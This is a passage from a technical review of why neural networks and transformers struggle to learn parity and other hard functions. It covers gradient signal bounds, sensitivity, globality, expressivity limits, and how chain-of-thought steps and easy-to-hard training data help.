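| 3 of 50 bits | 19,600 | G/140 |
| 4 of 30 bits | 27,405 | G/166 |
| any of 30 bits | 1.07 billion | G/32,768 |
| 10 of 100 bits | 1.7 × 10¹³ | G/4.2 million |

SGD does learn the small cases, even when nothing in the network favours small subsets. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network configurations on inputs of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits with subsets of k = 2, 3 and 4 bits. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more learning rates. A simplified transformer also succeeded, though less reliably. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, and even faster on larger problems.

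For most of each run the loss barely moved, and then it suddenly dropped. The timing of the drop doesn't fit a blind search that eventually succeeds by chance, although the loss curve looks like the result of one. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of the million runs did.

Barak and colleagues traced the success to a small difference between the slopes. For example, a hidden unit whose weights all start at 1 takes a majority vote, switching on when most of its inputs are +1. If a bit belongs to the hidden subset, the slope for its weight depends on how well the majority vote correlates with the parity of the other k − 1 bits in the subset. Otherwise, it depends on the correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits, so the relevant weights get slightly larger slopes. They gradually separate from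 the other weights long before the network's answers improve.

Measuring that difference takes roughly nᵏ⁻¹ examples. With 50 bits, that is 125,000 for a subset of four and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for a subset of ten.

On a task with three relevant bits out of 40, extra width stopped shortening training once the network was large. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proves that extra width can make up for a shortage of examples, so size does matter. But premise 4 gets some support, because the computation needed rises so steeply with k that realistic increases in size would let networks learn subsets only a few bits larger.

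Gradient descent is not the only reason this takes so much computation. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a form of SGD which uses only the sign of each slope needs about nᵏ queries in total, which is within logarithmic factors of the minimum for any method that learns from averages. Gaussian elimination is much faster, but only if every label is correct. When a small random fraction of the labels are wrong, researchers believe that every method needs a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this assumption. So with noisy labels, there may be no method much faster than gradient descent.

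### When the target is fixed

The proofs above don't explain why networks struggle with full parity, where all the bits count. They show that every method fails on some of the 2ᵈ parities, but one method could succeed on the full parity by having the answer built in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that a parity known in advance isn't hard to learn, given a suitable network. A proof of failure on one fixed target therefore has to specify the network and its initialization.

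In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied a standard network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and starting weights drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They proved that noisy gradient descent with a simple correlation loss needs exponentially many steps to make any meaningful progress on a large parity, including the parity of all the input bits. For nearly all random weights, the slopes are so small that the noise dominates and the weights change at random. Yet a network of this kind can compute the parity exactly with one more hidden unit than there are relevant bits.

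Changing only the starting weights can reverse the result. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proved that a similar network learns full parity efficiently if each hidden weight starts at exactly +1 or −1. With such weights, a unit's weighted sum gives the number of input bits that differ in sign from their weights. Whether that number is odd or even determines the parity, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. The hidden layer already contains the necessary counts, so training only has to combine them. With enough hidden units (on the order of d⁴ for ReLU), this can be done in one full gradient step on the output weights.

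Gaussian weights make the counts hard to tell apart. The ±1 start still works after small random changes to the weights, with a standard deviation of up to about 1/d, but the researchers' analysis and experiments indicate that it stops working when the changes are large. It is also specific to subsets that include all or nearly all of the bits, so it doesn't get around the limit for a parity chosen at random from all 2ᵈ.

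### Starting near a known solution

*Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (Nye and Saxe, ICLR workshop, 2018) describes an earlier experiment on how close the starting weights must be to a good solution for training to find it. Nye and Saxe wrote down weights that compute full parity as a tree. Each layer of the tree combines neighbouring bits in pairs, so 32 bits reduce to one in five layers. They added random noise to these weights and trained the network with Adam, using inputs of 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits. They trained the 32-bit networks on 100,000 batches of 1,000 random strings.

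With a little noise, training removed the error and recovered parity. It failed with more noise, and also when it started from typical random weights. Keeping the right connections and training only their strengths allowed it to succeed from somewhat further away, but still not from typical random values.

Their other task was the fast Fourier transform. The Fourier transform converts a list of n measurements, such as a snippet of sound, into the strengths of n frequencies. Calculating it directly takes about n² multiplications, while the fast version reuses intermediate results and needs only about n log n. For 32 inputs, a network without nonlinear functions uses 1,024 connections in one layer to carry out the direct method. The fast method uses 320, with two connections per unit in each of five layers.

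Because the transform is linear, Nye and Saxe could calculate the exact gradient over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. They penalized large weights to encourage the network to drop connections. The network recovered the sparse solution when training started near that solution, but from random weights it never found one whose number of connections grew only as n log n.

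The network gave wrong answers on parity, whereas on the Fourier task it failed to find a way to do the calculation with fewer multiplications than a denser network would use. This second failure could still be expensive for a company that pays for every multiplication.

Nye and Saxe suggested that deep learning may depend on architectures that impose the right structure, and the Fourier case supports this. In *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations*, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019) restricted each layer of a network to a sparse pattern of connections based on a general divide-and-conquer layout. Training then recovered the fast Fourier transform almost exactly for up to 1,024 inputs. For parity, however, training failed even when Nye and Saxe fixed the correct connections. Both experiments concern a few specific networks, and neither rules out success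 with other starting weights or much larger networks.

### A network that can learn whatever is learnable

Abbe and Sandon also proved a positive result. If some method can learn a task from examples, using time and data that grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, then SGD can train some network of manageable size to almost the same accuracy in a manageable number of steps. The network needs suitable starting weights, but these don't depend on which function it has to learn. For random parities, the network can carry out Gaussian elimination.

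The construction turns the network into a computer. Some parts hold and run a program, while other weights serve as memory. Abbe and Sandon designed the memory so that the gradient from an example changes particular weights in a controlled way, so SGD writes to memory as it trains the network. SGD changes nothing when the network already predicts the label correctly, so the program would miss those examples. For the general result, they added random bits to the input to correct the resulting bias. The construction tolerates a small amount of noise in the weights.

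This success doesn't contradict their proof that noisy full gradient descent fails on parity. Here SGD takes one example at a time, and the gradient from a single example can reveal that example completely. Full gradient descent averages over all inputs, which leaves only the tiny signal from the earlier calculation.

Real training lies between these cases because it averages over batches and rounds the results. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how SGD's power depends on the batch size, b, and the spacing, ρ, between the values a rounded slope can take. If b × ρ is less than 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any method that learns from examples. If b × ρ² exceeds a certain multiple of log n, SGD can learn no more than a method that uses statistical queries.

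A yes-or-no quantity averaged over b examples is always a multiple of 1/b, so rounding finer than that preserves the exact count. The network can then isolate a single example by using narrower and narrower yes-or-no quantities. With a rounding precision of ρ = 1/256, this works for batches smaller than 32. The statistical query limit applies only at batch sizes well above 65,000. Large language models usually train with big batches and low precision, which brings them closer to the conditions where that limit applies.

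Abbe and Sandon's theorem rules out a blanket claim that SGD can't learn parity. Nobody would train a practical system the way they describe, since anyone who can write Gaussian elimination into the starting weights could simply run it. But a valid claim still has to restrict the design, the starting weights, the precision or the batch size, and usually several of these at once. For premise 3, a critic would need to show that the restrictions hold for the systems companies build.

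### How natural text differs

The hidden-parity proofs also make strong assumptions about the data. The inputs are uniformly random bits, so no bit helps predict another. The target comes from a very large set of mutually uncorrelated functions, and finding only some of the relevant bits does not improve predictions of the target.

In text, by contrast, seeing only the word "thanks" makes "for" a more likely next word, and each further word of context tends to improve the guess. Millidge's case for scaling depends on easy-to-hard patterns like these. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites many studies in which models' predictions closely track n-gram probabilities (how often short runs of words occur), especially early in training. In one of those studies, rules built from n-grams picked the same most likely next token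 as the model 68 to 79% of the time.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks individual tokens and measures how much preceding text a model needs for each one to get 90% of the benefit of the full context. Models learned the tokens that need little context earliest, and the average learning time kept rising up to those that need more than 256 tokens. The models were still learning long-range patterns, but more slowly.

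Simple patterns can also reveal deeper ones. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) studies artificial languages with a hidden grammar. The data needed to memorise every possible context grows exponentially with the context's length. But an ideal learner can reconstruct the grammar from correlations between tokens and so predict with much less data, whereas a random parity of many bits has no such simpler correlations to learn from.

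Text may explain a hard task as well as give examples of it. A model that has read about parity could work through the bits one at a time, and *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows how much writing out the steps can help. The hardness proofs assume that the learner gets only strings and labels, and no explanation of the task.

Some text resembles a hidden parity. Good encryption, for example, is designed so that nobody can learn anything useful about the key from a message's statistics, so a language model can't be expected to learn to read encrypted messages from examples. Few people would count that against its general intelligence, since people can't do it either. Furman and colleagues call the worst-case results clearly unrealistic as a description of practical deep learning, but add that nobody has fully identified the structure that makes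 practical targets easier. The proofs would support premise 3 more directly if scientific reasoning or planning depended on many facts that are useful only in combination. Barak and colleagues left open how often natural tasks contain such subproblems.

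## Why do transformers fail to learn some functions they can represent?

The hidden-parity proofs apply to networks of any design. Transformers also have difficulties of their own, largely because attention averages over many positions. Some of these difficulties limit what a transformer can compute, whatever its weights, and others make good weights hard for training to find.

### What one pass can compute

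Computer scientists describe the limits of a single forward pass in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate can have any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1).

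A transformer resembles such a circuit because its depth doesn't depend on the length of the input (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends this to precision far higher than anyone could use in practice. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that if the precision doesn't grow at all, a transformer is confined to AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates, because it can no longer count without limit.

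Parity is in TC⁰. The hand-built parity network counts ones with threshold units, and a majority gate with some inputs fixed at 0 or 1 can replace a threshold unit. Tasks with many steps that depend on one another, such as following a long chain of links, probably lie outside TC⁰. If so, no fixed-depth transformer can do them in one pass for every input length.

A model that writes many tokens is also limited in which texts it can produce. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) counts the texts that prompts can make a given model write if it always picks the most probable next token. Different texts need different prompts, and a model that rounds its numbers can distinguish only a limited number of prompts. Suppose each position in the prompt holds 1,000 numbers and the model can distinguish 100 values of each. One position then has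 10²⁰⁰⁰ distinguishable states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are also 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 400 tokens, so one-position prompts cannot produce most longer texts. Each extra position in the prompt raises the limit by 400 tokens.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of models with up to 3 billion parameters and used gradient descent to find one to five prompt vectors that would make a model reproduce a chosen passage exactly. The vectors did not have to match real words. This nearly always worked up to a certain passage length, which grew in proportion to the number of vectors, but success fell quickly beyond that length. The theoretical limit was 8 to 20 times the measured limit, or 5 to 11 times after corrections for how models use their internal space.

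The result is less surprising for prompts made of ordinary tokens, because no deterministic program could produce most longer texts from the limited number of ten-token prompts. A stronger theorem shows that a given transformer can write only finitely many texts in this way, even if prompts can be any length. This theorem also assumes that the model can't distinguish two prompts if they contain nearly the same mixture of token vectors. As support, Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy collapsed on strings beyond a certain length. But the models were never trained on strings longer than 50 tokens, so the failure may come from the training rather than the architecture.

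All of these limits hold however the weights are set, so they bear on premise 1 and not on premise 3.

### Sensitivity

Researchers often explain such failures by the function's sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a given input that would each change the output if flipped alone. For example, majority on five bits outputs 1 if the input has more ones than zeros. At 11100, flipping any of the three ones changes the output and flipping a zero doesn't, so the sensitivity is 3. At 11110 the sensitivity is 0, because no single flip changes the output. The function "first bit" outputs the first bit, so its sensitivity is 1 at every input. Flipping any bit changes parity, so its sensitivity always equals the length of the input.

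| Function | Sensitivity of the 32 five-bit strings | Average | Average at 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 5 for all of them | 5 | 101 |
| Majority | 3 for 20 strings, 0 for 12 | 1.9 | about 8 |
| First bit | 1 for all of them | 1 | 1 |

Transformers tend to compute functions with low average sensitivity even before training. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) gave transformers and LSTMs random weights and measured the sensitivity of the functions they computed, mostly on 20-bit strings. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal state. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers were much more likely than the LSTMs to compute very insensitive functions. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use,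 both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

The difference persisted through training. The researchers labelled 1,000 random 40-bit strings by coin flip and trained transformers and LSTMs until they fitted every label. The functions that both kinds of network learned became more sensitive during training, but those learned by the transformers remained much less sensitive than those learned by the LSTMs.

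This bias often helps. When the answer depended on only a few of the bits and 10% of the training labels were wrong, the transformers still did almost perfectly on new strings, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did badly. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the bias may be one reason transformers work so well in practice. The bias can also hurt. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines noise in the input bits instead of the labels. In that setting, LSTMs generally fail and transformers learn only some functions. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to their preference for low sensitivity.

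### Why sensitive solutions are fragile

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the bias to the shape of the loss landscape. If attention spreads its weight evenly over 100 bits, flipping one of them changes the average by only about a hundredth. But flipping one bit always reverses the parity, so to compute parity, some later step must amplify that small change.

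Layer normalisation, which standard transformers use in every block to keep their numbers at a steady scale, can magnify small differences. It subtracts the mean from the list of numbers at each position and divides the result by their standard deviation, which is tiny when the numbers are nearly equal. Chiang and Cholak used this effect in 2022 to construct a transformer that computes parity. Hahn and Rofin proved that if the weights stay fixed, the amplification needed for parity keeps growing with the length of the input.

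Such a solution is fragile because it depends on several numbers staying almost equal, and a small random change to the weights tends to push them apart. If a wide transformer computes parity on very long inputs, with correct outputs of +1 and −1, even the slightest random change to its weights alters the output by an average squared amount of about 1 or more. A network that always output 0 would have an average squared error of 1. The good weights therefore lie in an extremely narrow minimum of the loss.

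Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. They then measured sharpness, which is how much small random changes to the trained weights affect the output. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority and first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose.

Sharpness may also explain how transformers handle inputs missing from their training data, since gradient descent tends to settle in flat minima. Hahn and Rofin labelled all 1,024 ten-bit strings with a random function and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. On the remaining strings, their answers followed a less sensitive function than the true one. When the researchers trained new transformers on all the strings, those that learned the less sensitive function ended in flatter minima.

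This theory describes the loss landscape but not the path that training takes through it, and it covers only encoders, meaning transformers without a causal mask. Gradient descent does sometimes reach a very sharp solution. Hahn and Rofin describe 39 runs that learned parity on 25-bit strings, in which the loss suddenly fell to zero just as the sharpness rose steeply. They had discarded the runs that didn't succeed, so 39 is not a success rate.

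### Counting the insensitive strings

An average leaves out a lot about a function. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér and colleagues study the whole sensitivity profile, which lists how many strings have sensitivity 0, how many have sensitivity 1, and so on. They consider a transformer with L layers and D numbers at each position, and draw its weights uniformly from a bounded region. With probability 1, it has at least

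N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0, for every sufficiently large length N. A function with fewer such strings is therefore one that almost no random transformer computes at long lengths. Parity and first bit have none at all. Majority has plenty: at 101 bits, about 84% of all strings have sensitivity 0.

The proof again relies on layer normalisation, which amplifies strongly only when all D numbers at some position are nearly equal. The chance that random weights bring them within a small distance δ of each other shrinks roughly like δ to the power D − 1. Without strong amplification, flipping one bit of a long string changes the output too little to turn a clear yes into a clear no. If this holds for every bit, the string has sensitivity 0. The chance of failure falls so fast with the length N that its sum over all lengths is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely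 many lengths fail.

Only about 63% of functions chosen at random have at least one string of sensitivity 0, so the result doesn't merely reflect how common such strings are.

Kövér and colleagues drew random transformer weights in four ways, with 500 transformers for each, and measured sensitivity on 100-bit strings. It was at or near 0 for the vast majority of the strings. They then trained transformers on 10,000 strings for each function. Every model trained on majority or first bit learned its function perfectly, but the models trained on parity did not learn it.

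### Why "first bit" causes no trouble in practice

The theorem puts first bit in the same category as parity, yet transformers learn it easily. This is possible because the theorem applies only when strings are "sufficiently large", which can mean very long. With six layers and a width of 512, the formula gives about N^37.6 strings of length N. At 100 bits that is around 10⁷⁵, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist, so the guarantee can't hold there. It can't hold below about 310 bits, and it may require much longer strings.

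The way attention weights are calculated also suggests why the difficulty appears only in very long strings. To output the first bit, a transformer must give the first position a large share of its attention weight, however many other positions there are. In a string of N bits, if all the other positions have a score of 0, the first needs a score of ln(N − 1) to receive half the weight. That is 4.6 for 100 bits and 13.8 for a million. A network with parameters of limited size can't raise the score without limit, but the required score grows so slowly that people may never use a string long enough to cause a failure.

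There is another reason not to read too much into results about "long enough" inputs. Real transformers add a small constant to the denominator in layer normalisation to prevent division by zero, which caps the amplification. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with any such constant and weights of limited size, a transformer fails on long enough inputs for every function whose answer ever changes, including majority, which their own transformers learned perfectly at 100 bits.

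### Can training reach what random weights miss?

The theorem concerns random weights, but training moves weights away from their random starting values. Random weights almost never produce grammatical English, yet training finds weights that do. A simpler example is a network with two weights whose loss is the square of the first. A random start has zero probability of landing exactly on the line where the first weight is zero, but gradient descent moves towards that line from any starting point.

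The zero probability also depends on requiring correct answers at every length. Any single length has finitely many strings, so if a transformer gets them all right by some margin, a small enough change to its weights leaves every answer the same. The weights that work then fill a region with nonzero volume, although it may be tiny. Hahn and Rofin's 25-bit runs ended in such a region.

Kövér and colleagues defend the inference partly by arguing that Bayesian updating can never raise a probability from zero, though they acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference. The plain-language summary on the conference's website adds that "training cannot easily navigate there either". The failed parity runs are consistent with this, but the theorem doesn't establish it. A proof about the slopes themselves is better evidence for premise 3. Shoshani and Shamir gave one for full parity,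 but it covers a simpler network than a transformer.

Training can also miss a known solution and find another that works just as well. A simple hand-made solution for majority uses attention to weigh all tokens equally, averages them, and checks whether the average exceeds one half. An informal experiment in 2026 trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and one number per token. With the Adam optimiser, all ten runs learned the task from 11-bit strings and scored 100% on 301-bit strings.

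None of the ten runs had learned to weigh all tokens equally. Each token gave about three times as much weight to tokens of its own value as to tokens of the opposite value. This exaggerates the majority without changing which value is in the majority. If 60% of the bits are ones, for example, the final average is about 62%. A check for the hand-made weights would have counted all ten as failures.

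The choice of optimiser made a big difference. When trained with plain SGD, the same network did no better than chance, and one with a width of 1,024 stalled at around 95% accuracy and didn't generalise to longer strings.

The training data mattered too. Networks trained on strings of odd length generalised reliably, but accuracy fell to 71% with strings of even length because of ties. About 22% of the even-length strings had equal numbers of ones and zeros, so they had no majority, but the experiment had labelled them all 0. Accuracy rose to 96% without the ties, though someone looking only at the original scores could easily have blamed the architecture.

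### The globality barrier

Besides sensitivity to single-bit changes, a function may be hard to learn because a network has to combine many input tokens to get any information about the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the globality degree, the smallest number of tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the whole input, carry a usable amount of information about the answer. For the parity of k hidden bits out of n, the globality degree is k, as long as k is at most half of n.

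Their main example is chaining syllogisms: if a implies b and b implies c, then a implies c. If we draw each statement as a point and each implication as an arrow, one statement implies another when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. With 24 arrows drawn at random among 24 points, a transformer got over 80% of the answers right after about 2,000 training steps. But further tests suggested that it was using shortcuts, such as counting the arrows at each point.

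Abbe and colleagues designed the cycle task to remove the shortcuts. The arrows form either one loop of 2n points or two separate loops of n points, and the task is to determine whether two marked points are connected. In the single loop, the marked points are n steps apart. Every point has one arrow in and one arrow out in both cases, and any set of n − 1 arrows is equally likely to come from either case. A network that combines information from fewer than n arrows can therefore do no better than chance.

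They trained GPT-2-style models with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, using 512 new examples at each step. The number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. For n = 7 and above, the smallest model did not reach that accuracy within 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples. The puzzle has only 14 arrows at n = 7, and a person can solve it by tracing them with a finger.

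The puzzle is small, which suggests that the problem lies in the training. A transformer could join arrows in pairs to make two-step links, then join those to make four-step links, then eight-step links. The puzzle needs only seven steps, so three rounds of joining are enough, and a few layers should be able to represent a solution.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove that high globality prevents learning in one variant of the cycle task, which has either three loops of n points or one loop of 3n. In this variant, gradient descent with limited precision or added noise fails even if the transformer's size and the number of steps grow as any fixed power of n.

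The theorem assumes that the weights and position vectors start out random and that there is no causal mask. A mask, or position vectors that single out the relevant tokens, could make some of these tasks easier. The experiments also trained models from scratch and required an answer in one pass, but writing out suitable intermediate steps can overcome the barrier.

Sensitivity and globality lead to different predictions about how hard full parity is to learn. Its sensitivity is as high as possible, but its globality is minimal because the number of ones determines the answer. If the conjecture is right, transformers should be able to learn full parity efficiently, at least well enough to beat guessing. The failures that Kövér and colleagues saw at 100 bits don't refute the conjecture, which concerns how difficulty grows with length, but they do suggest that low globality isn't enough to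 make a function easy to learn in practice.

The cycle task supports premise 4 better than the small parity networks do, because the amount of training needed grew in the same way at three model sizes. It is also closer to what people mean by reasoning. But 85 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and most real chains of inference contain partial clues that the cycle task is designed to remove.

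### What trained transformers provably learn

Some proofs show that gradient descent can learn certain functions. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a one-layer transformer trained to imitate a "teacher", a fixed function that supplies the right answers. Each teacher averages the inputs at certain fixed positions, multiplies the result by a matrix, and may apply a simple nonlinear function. These teachers include several standard building blocks, such as a convolutional layer with average pooling, which averages the layer's results over groups of neighbouring patches.

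Gradient descent recovers both the positions and the matrix. After T steps, the loss exceeds the best possible loss by an amount proportional to 1/T, so halving that excess takes about twice as many steps. Zhang and colleagues also proved that training can't converge faster than this.

These tasks are easier to learn than parity because shifting attention slightly towards one of the right positions slightly improves the predictions, and the next training step can build on that.

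The proof assumes that attention depends only on position, not on token content, that the inputs are random Gaussian numbers, and that gradient descent uses the exact average over all possible inputs. In experiments that didn't fully meet these assumptions, including some on real data, training still converged as predicted. But a single layer that averages fixed positions is far from a language model, so we can't infer much from the proof about the abilities that critics think are missing.

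Transformers can learn hidden parities under favourable conditions. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, proved that a transformer with one attention head for each of the k relevant bits can learn to find those bits. The number of weights it needs depends on k, not on the length of the string. A network without attention needs more weights as the string gets longer, because it must connect to all the bits that might matter.

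Here too, the setting removes much of the difficulty. The designer knows k in advance and fixes the last part of the network to compute parity from the bits the attention heads select. Training only has to get the heads to select the right bits. Training also uses exact gradients over every possible string, so sampling noise can't hide the weak signal from the target.

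## Do worked steps and easier examples remove these barriers?

Most of the failures so far happen when a network has to produce its answer in a single pass. A language model can instead write a chain of thought and build on its intermediate results. This changes what a transformer can compute and, if the training data include the steps, what gradient descent can learn.

### What writing adds to a transformer's power

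A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a fixed table of rules and a tape of symbols, and at each step it reads one symbol, replaces it, and moves along the tape. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens.

Each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so to find the symbol on the current square, it adds up the moves so far to work out where the machine is, then uses attention to find what the machine last wrote there. Attention computes averages rather than sums, and averages at different positions have different denominators, so the construction uses layer normalisation to cancel the denominators.

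How much the steps help depends on how many there are:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| About n² | Decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

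The gains over a single pass depend on widely believed conjectures, such as TC⁰ being smaller than the classes above it. The construction also uses idealised attention and a slightly non-standard normalisation, though later work needs less idealisation. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a simulation with ordinary softmax attention and low precision, but the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of t. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) cites a proof that even a transformer with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision can run any program if it can write enough steps and look back far enough.

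So a model can exceed the limits of a single pass by writing out steps, though this can take many tokens. When n is 1,000, n² is already a million tokens. These results also cover only expressivity. Parity is in TC⁰, so a transformer doesn't need written steps to compute it, but the steps help it learn to do so.

### An eight-bit parity as a running total

To find the parity of 10110010, a person can go through the bits from left to right and keep track of the parity so far:

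| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the bottom row after the first depends on just two bits, the previous entry and the new bit. It equals the new bit if the previous entry is 0, and the opposite of the new bit if the previous entry is 1.

Now suppose these eight bits are hidden among 64. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose them, so by the gradient theorem for parities, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than G/66,500. If the training data include the running total, the model has the previous entry at each step and only has to find one of the 64 bits. The theorem's upper bound then rises to G/8.

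Among strings where the previous entry is 0, the right bit always matches the new entry, while any other bit matches it half the time. Shifting attention slightly towards the right bit therefore improves the prediction, which gives gradient descent a signal.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves this idea for a one-layer transformer whose steps combine the bits in pairs along a tree. With teacher forcing, one gradient update is enough to learn any hidden parity on d-bit strings from slightly more than d² examples, ignoring constants. The network's last part is fixed and already computes the parity of two bits, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

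Without teacher forcing, a mistake in an early step ruins all the later ones. The proof avoids this with a filter that blanks out the later levels of the tree until the earlier ones are correct. Training then takes log₂ k updates for k relevant bits, so 32 bits take five updates.

The accompanying experiment used 100,000 strings of 64 bits each, with 32 relevant bits per string. A transformer trained only on the final answer stayed at chance, even though it could make as many intermediate passes as it needed. Training on the steps with neither teacher forcing nor the filter reduced the errors on the steps, but the final answer never beat chance. The transformer solved the problem when either teacher forcing or the filter was added.

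In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted how many examples GPT-2-style transformers need to learn parities of hidden bits in 100-bit strings. When the data included the running total, a transformer with one layer and one attention head learned parities of 20 to 100 hidden bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden bits. Without the running total, the same transformer failed to learn a parity of four hidden bits within the limit of 10 million examples.

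Wen and colleagues also proved that learning without steps takes exponentially many examples, but only if training has limited memory and goes through the data a fixed number of times. Repeating the data helped in their experiments. On 20-bit strings with six hidden bits, almost every transformer they tried learned the task without steps after 1,000 passes through the same 10,000 strings, while five passes were enough with the steps.

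A transformer succeeded when trained on 50,000 repeated strings but failed when trained on a million. The theory behind the one-update theorem suggests that a small sample can give a stronger signal because different parities are slightly correlated on it, but uncorrelated over all possible strings. For premise 3, this means that failure on a stream of new examples doesn't show that gradient descent can't find the weights at all.

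### Agnostic, educated and inductive scratchpads

Giving a model room to write before it answers isn't enough by itself. Abbe and colleagues call the tokens a model writes before its answer a scratchpad. In an agnostic scratchpad, the model can write anything, and training scores only the final answer. They proved that an agnostic scratchpad doesn't get a randomly initialised transformer past the globality barrier on the three-loop version of the cycle task.

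With an educated scratchpad, the training data include the intermediate steps the model should write. For a hidden parity, writing a running total reduces the globality from k to 2. For the cycle task, tracing the loop from one of the marked points reduces the globality from at least n to 3. Transformers learned both tasks easily with these scratchpads.

The models didn't always generalize to longer problems. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on graphs of 24 points in which the trace took six steps. It learned to solve these perfectly but failed on graphs of the same size that needed twelve steps.

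An inductive scratchpad hides every earlier step except the latest one and renumbers the positions, so the model processes each step as if it were the first. With this scratchpad, the transformer also handled the twelve-step graphs. On parity, transformers trained on up to 30 bits worked on strings of 50 to 55 bits, depending on the run. On addition, they went from 10 digits in training to 18, or from 4 to 26 when the numbers were written in a less natural format.

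The inductive scratchpad works because its designer knows that the task repeats one operation and that the model can ignore everything but the current state. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many such tasks might learn to use the format on new ones, but they left this for later work.

### Easier examples, in order or mixed together

Worked steps spread a calculation over many tokens. Another approach keeps the one-token answer and adds easier versions of the problem to the training data. A curriculum presents them from easy to hard.

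Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied chains of lookups in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. For example, a user might tell a model that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then ask when John plays. The model has to supply the fact that quarterbacks play football. In their k-fold task, the model alternates between k lookup tables in the prompt and k hidden tables that it must learn. Each table rearranges the same N items.

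A transformer can solve this with log₂ k + 1 layers, so five layers are enough for sixteen folds. The first layer learns the hidden tables, and the later ones join links in pairs, as in the short solution to the cycle task. But any statistical query method that trains only on full-length chains needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows like N to a power proportional to k. A number of examples roughly proportional to kN contains enough information to identify the tables, so the difficulty isn't a lack of data.

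Starting with shorter chains removes the difficulty. If training begins with one-fold examples, then moves to two-fold, four-fold and so on, with each stage training one more layer, the number of examples needed grows only as k⁴N⁶ (ignoring logarithmic factors).

Wang and colleagues proved that the same number is enough when all the lengths are mixed together from the start. Until a layer has learned its part, it spreads its attention evenly over every position, so its output carries no useful information and the layers above it get a gradient of almost zero. The first layer therefore learns first, from the easiest examples, and the second layer can then use its output to learn. The examples don't need to be sorted because the network can only learn them from easiest to hardest.

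The researchers also tried this with a standard transformer and the Adam optimiser. It failed when trained on four-fold chains alone, but it learned them from 100,000 examples that mixed one-, two- and four-fold chains. The theorems cover a simpler transformer, in which the researchers fixed some of the weights to suit the solution.

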